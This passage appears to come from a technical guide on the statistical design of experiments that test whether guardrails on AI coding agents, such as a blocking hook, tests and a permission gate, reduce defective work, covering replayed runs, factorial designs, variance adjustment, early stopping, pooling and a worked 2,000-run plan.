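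Repetition matters because a restarted agent may succeed where it failed before. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. They restored a failed run to an earlier step, replaced one action and let the agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also replayed the agent's original action five times. The candidate runs included 78 failures on tasks where the agent had failed repeatedly. In 16 of these, the agent succeeded in at least two of the five placebo replays. Without the placebo, researchers would credit a guard with such recoveries.

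*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) copies coding runs in this way to produce training signals. In one case, an agent fixes a bug with a small edit and passes all tests, while the alternative continuation rewrites more code and breaks a test that used to pass. The difference could be due to chance because there is only one continuation on each side.

The copy has to be complete. *StateGuard* (2026) discards any branch whose replayed part differs from the original run. Canale and Soulis check that every replayed action gives exactly the same output, which is possible because their simulated shop is deterministic. A coding agent that has written to a live database or called an outside service may have changed something the team can't copy. The design also shares the limits of the would-fire comparison, so it can't measure a rules file.

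### Tasks with planted defects

If every task leads the agent to the mistake, the hook would fire in every run instead of 2% of them. If these runs behave like the shop's runs in which the hook would fire, 36 per arm would be enough. As with the traps in *AgentGuard*, the result applies to ordinary work only if the team knows how often such situations occur there and the agent responds the same way to planted and natural ones.

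A milder version picks real tasks that seem likely to show a difference. *Harness or Model?* (2026) screened 256 tasks and found 24 on which two agent products disagreed. It put all 24 into a final pool of 80, which raised their share from 9.4% to 30%. Its averages therefore apply only to that enriched pool. If the other 56 tasks are a random draw from the remaining 232, giving each of those 56 a weight of about 4 restores the original mix. Some of the 24 will also have disagreed only by chance, so a team has to measure the effect on fresh runs.

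### Switching several guards on and off at once

The shop has four guards and may want to know which of them work. Four separate experiments would take 7,200 runs to detect a 5-point effect of each guard. In a *factorial experiment*, the team switches each guard on or off at random for every run, which gives 16 combinations. Each guard is on in half of the runs and off in the other half, so every run helps estimate the average effect of every guard, and 1,800 runs are enough for all four.

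A factorial experiment averages each guard's effect over the settings of the other guards. In the earlier example, the hook prevents 6 defects per 1,000 runs on its own but only 3 when the test is already in place, so the experiment would estimate its effect as 4.5. The hook's effect therefore depends on the test. Measuring this dependence, called an *interaction*, takes four times as many runs as measuring an average effect of the same size.

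A factorial experiment is less suited to measuring the guards' combined effect. The test's average contribution is 3.5 defects and the other guard's is 4.5, which add up to the 8 that the two prevent together. With four guards, adding the average contributions still gives the correct total if no three guards interact, but the standard error is twice that of directly comparing all guards on with all guards off in the same number of runs.

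*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used this design to test four additions to a coding agent. It ran 8 of the 16 combinations, chosen so that no average effect was mixed up with an interaction between two additions. However, two of the additions relied on the same file-checking program, which blurred the estimate for one of them. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) plans an experiment with 16 of the 32 combinations of five additions, including a gate that asks for permission. Leaving out combinations saves little when guards are easy to switch on and off, because precision depends on the total number of runs.

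### Adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks

When each arm has its own tasks, one arm may get harder ones by chance. If the team has a measure of difficulty from before the experiment, it can correct for this. Online experimenters call the method CUPED, and *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) sets out the derivation. For each arm,

adjusted defect rate = observed defect rate − θ × (mean difficulty in this arm − mean difficulty overall)

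The best choice of θ is the covariance of outcome and difficulty divided by the variance of difficulty. It reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between a task's difficulty score and its outcome.

If the difficulty score is the outcome of one earlier run of the same task without guards, ρ equals the shop's intraclass correlation of 0.6, and the 69,000 runs per arm fall to about 44,000. Five earlier runs per task would reduce that to about 33,000, and perfect knowledge of each task's risk would reduce it to 28,000. A paired test needs about as many runs as that last figure because pairing removes the same variation, so the two savings can't be added together.

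Adjustment is most useful for tasks that the agent will do only once. For these tasks, the team has to predict difficulty from information such as the module or the length of the request. If the prediction had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, it would reduce the number of runs needed by only 9%. The prediction must use only information available before the run. The number of files edited, for example, could depend on the guards, and adjusting for it would then remove part of their effect.

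### Random assignment in production

The shop's agent already does 100 tasks a week, so the experiment needs no extra runs if the harness randomly sets the hook to active or silent for each task. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, tests versions of its harness this way on real usage. One outcome it measures is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after a fixed time. The Keep Rate is easy to measure at scale, but users can keep defective code, and they can delete code for reasons other than defects.

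The shop would need 36 weeks to complete the 3,600 runs of the would-fire comparison, but more than 26 years to complete the comparison of all runs. The would-fire comparison would produce about 11 additional defective runs in the arm without the hook. That may be acceptable for most guards, but not for one that stops the agent from deleting a database.

Random assignment also means that both arms run in the same period, which avoids the biases of a before-and-after comparison. *MCPHunt* (2026), which tests whether agents leak data between connected tools, originally compared runs with a guard to older runs without one. It now includes a correction stating that the guard was only one of several differences between the two sets of runs, and relies instead on a smaller experiment that ran both arms on the same day.

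However, tasks in one codebase are not fully separate. A defect that an unguarded run leaves can cause problems in a later guarded run, which makes the two arms look more alike.

### Stopping early

A team that checks its results after each fifth of the runs and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has a 14% chance of a false positive, not 5%. *CELEUS* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals may no longer be valid when someone watches them to decide when to stop, and it builds intervals for model evaluations that remain valid at any stopping point.

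A simpler solution is to decide in advance when to check the results. With five evenly spaced checks, a p-value threshold of 0.016 at each keeps the total false-positive rate at 5%. If the true effect is the one the team planned for, this takes about a fifth fewer runs on average than a test with a single check at the end. If there is no effect, the test will usually run to the end and take 23% more runs. So early stopping saves far fewer runs than leaving out those in which no guardrail fires, unless the effect is much larger than expected. Tests that stop early also tend to overestimate the effect.

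*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a different rule, which stops the test once the estimate is precise enough, whatever its direction. The method requires tasks in random order and a model that doesn't change during the test. If the shop ran its easiest tasks first, a test that stopped early would estimate the effect on easy tasks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that some sequential methods assume independent observations, and that repeated runs of one task are not independent.

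### Pooling several small tests

Suppose the shop's company tests the hook in five repositories, each with 36 would-fire runs per arm, so that each estimate has a standard error of about 11 points. In a *hierarchical model*, the five true effects are assumed to differ but come from a common distribution, and each estimate is moved towards the average. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points and the average fall is 30 points, a measured fall of 50 points in one repository would be adjusted to about 34. The average itself has a standard error of about 5 points, half that of a single repository's test.

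*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used such a model in a randomized trial that compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet on five laboratory tasks. For agents, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) carries the uncertainty from single runs through to tasks and groups of tasks.

Pooling helps only if the tests are similar enough. *PACE* (2026) combined 334 comparisons from seven studies of systems with several cooperating agents, and attributes 93% of the variation in results to real differences between the comparisons rather than chance. An average over results that differ this much is a poor guide to the effect in the next system. Five tests are also too few to estimate well how much the true effects vary, so the pooled result depends partly on an assumption about that variation.

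### Plain reruns and a margin fixed in advance

A team can add a second control arm, a plain rerun of the first, to any design. Any difference between the two control arms comes from noise, drift or a fault in the experiment. Liu and Han show why this is useful. With one model, their three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other on the first run of the larger task set. On the second run, one harness trailed another by 3.4 points, a significant gap even after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.024). Anyone who had made only the second run would have reported an effect, but no difference was significant over both runs together.

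The second control arm adds few runs because the team can combine both control arms for the main comparison. Three equal arms need only 12.5% more runs in total than two equal arms to give that comparison the same precision.

The other safeguard, for tests that find no effect, is an *equivalence test*. A team sets a margin in advance and concludes that any effect is too small to matter only if the whole 90% interval lies inside it. Liu and Han used margins of 2, 3 and 5 points, and 8 of their 12 comparisons between two harnesses on a single model fell within the 5-point margin. Hua plans an equivalence test for a comparison of three harnesses, each with and without a verification gate. In a related test of whether the gate reduces the amount of defective work that gets through, Hua would also run the same final check on every task in both arms, so that a stricter gate doesn't look worse just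 because it reveals more failures.

Equivalence tests also need many runs. If the guards have no effect and the defect rate is 20%, showing that the effect is within 1 point takes about 27,000 runs per arm with separate tasks. If the test compares only would-fire runs, a margin of 0.5 points over all runs becomes a margin of 25 points, so about 3,400 runs per arm are enough.

### A plan for 2,000 runs

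Suppose the shop can run the agent 2,000 times in total. The table shows the smallest effect each design could detect. For the last two rows, suppose also that the hook would fire in 2% of runs and that half of those would otherwise end in a defect.

| Design | Minimum detectable effect over all runs | Guards it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, 1,000 runs per arm | 4.8 points | Any |
| The same 1,000 tasks in both arms | 3.2 points | Any |
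| Would-fire runs only, 1,000 runs per arm | 0.75 points | Inactive until they fire |
| Copies at the first firing | 0.4 points | Inactive until they fire |

The team chooses the last design. It takes 1,800 past tasks, about 18 weeks of work, and runs the agent once on each in a sandbox with the hook silent. It expects the hook to fire about 36 times. Each time, the harness copies the run and lets the original continue. It then restores the copy four times, twice with the command blocked and twice with it allowed. That adds 144 continuations to the 1,800 original runs, for a total of 1,944.

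The two allowed continuations are plain reruns of each other. Comparing them with the original run shows whether restoring a copy changes the outcome. Reviewers judge all 180 patches without knowing which version they are reading. At ten minutes per patch, this takes 30 hours. The analysis averages the continuations for each firing, so 36 firings count as 36 observations. Before the first run, the team sets a margin of 0.5 points over all runs.

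If the hook works as in the running example, the test has about a 97% chance of detecting its effect. The estimate would be 0.6 points, with an interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. If the hook has no effect, the team has about an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.5 points or more. The team can use the same 1,800 runs to test other silent hooks, but each needs its own continuations and a stricter significance threshold. A hook that fires in 0.2% of runs would fire about four times, which is too few to tell whether it works.

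The plan can't measure the effect of the rules file or the prompt before the first edit, so it can't measure the guards' combined effect. To do that, the team would have to use its 2,000 runs for the paired comparison, which would probably miss any effect smaller than 3.2 points, or about a sixth of all defects. The result for the hook also applies only to the current model. After an upgrade, the team can leave the hook silent for another few hundred sandbox runs and see whether it would still fire.
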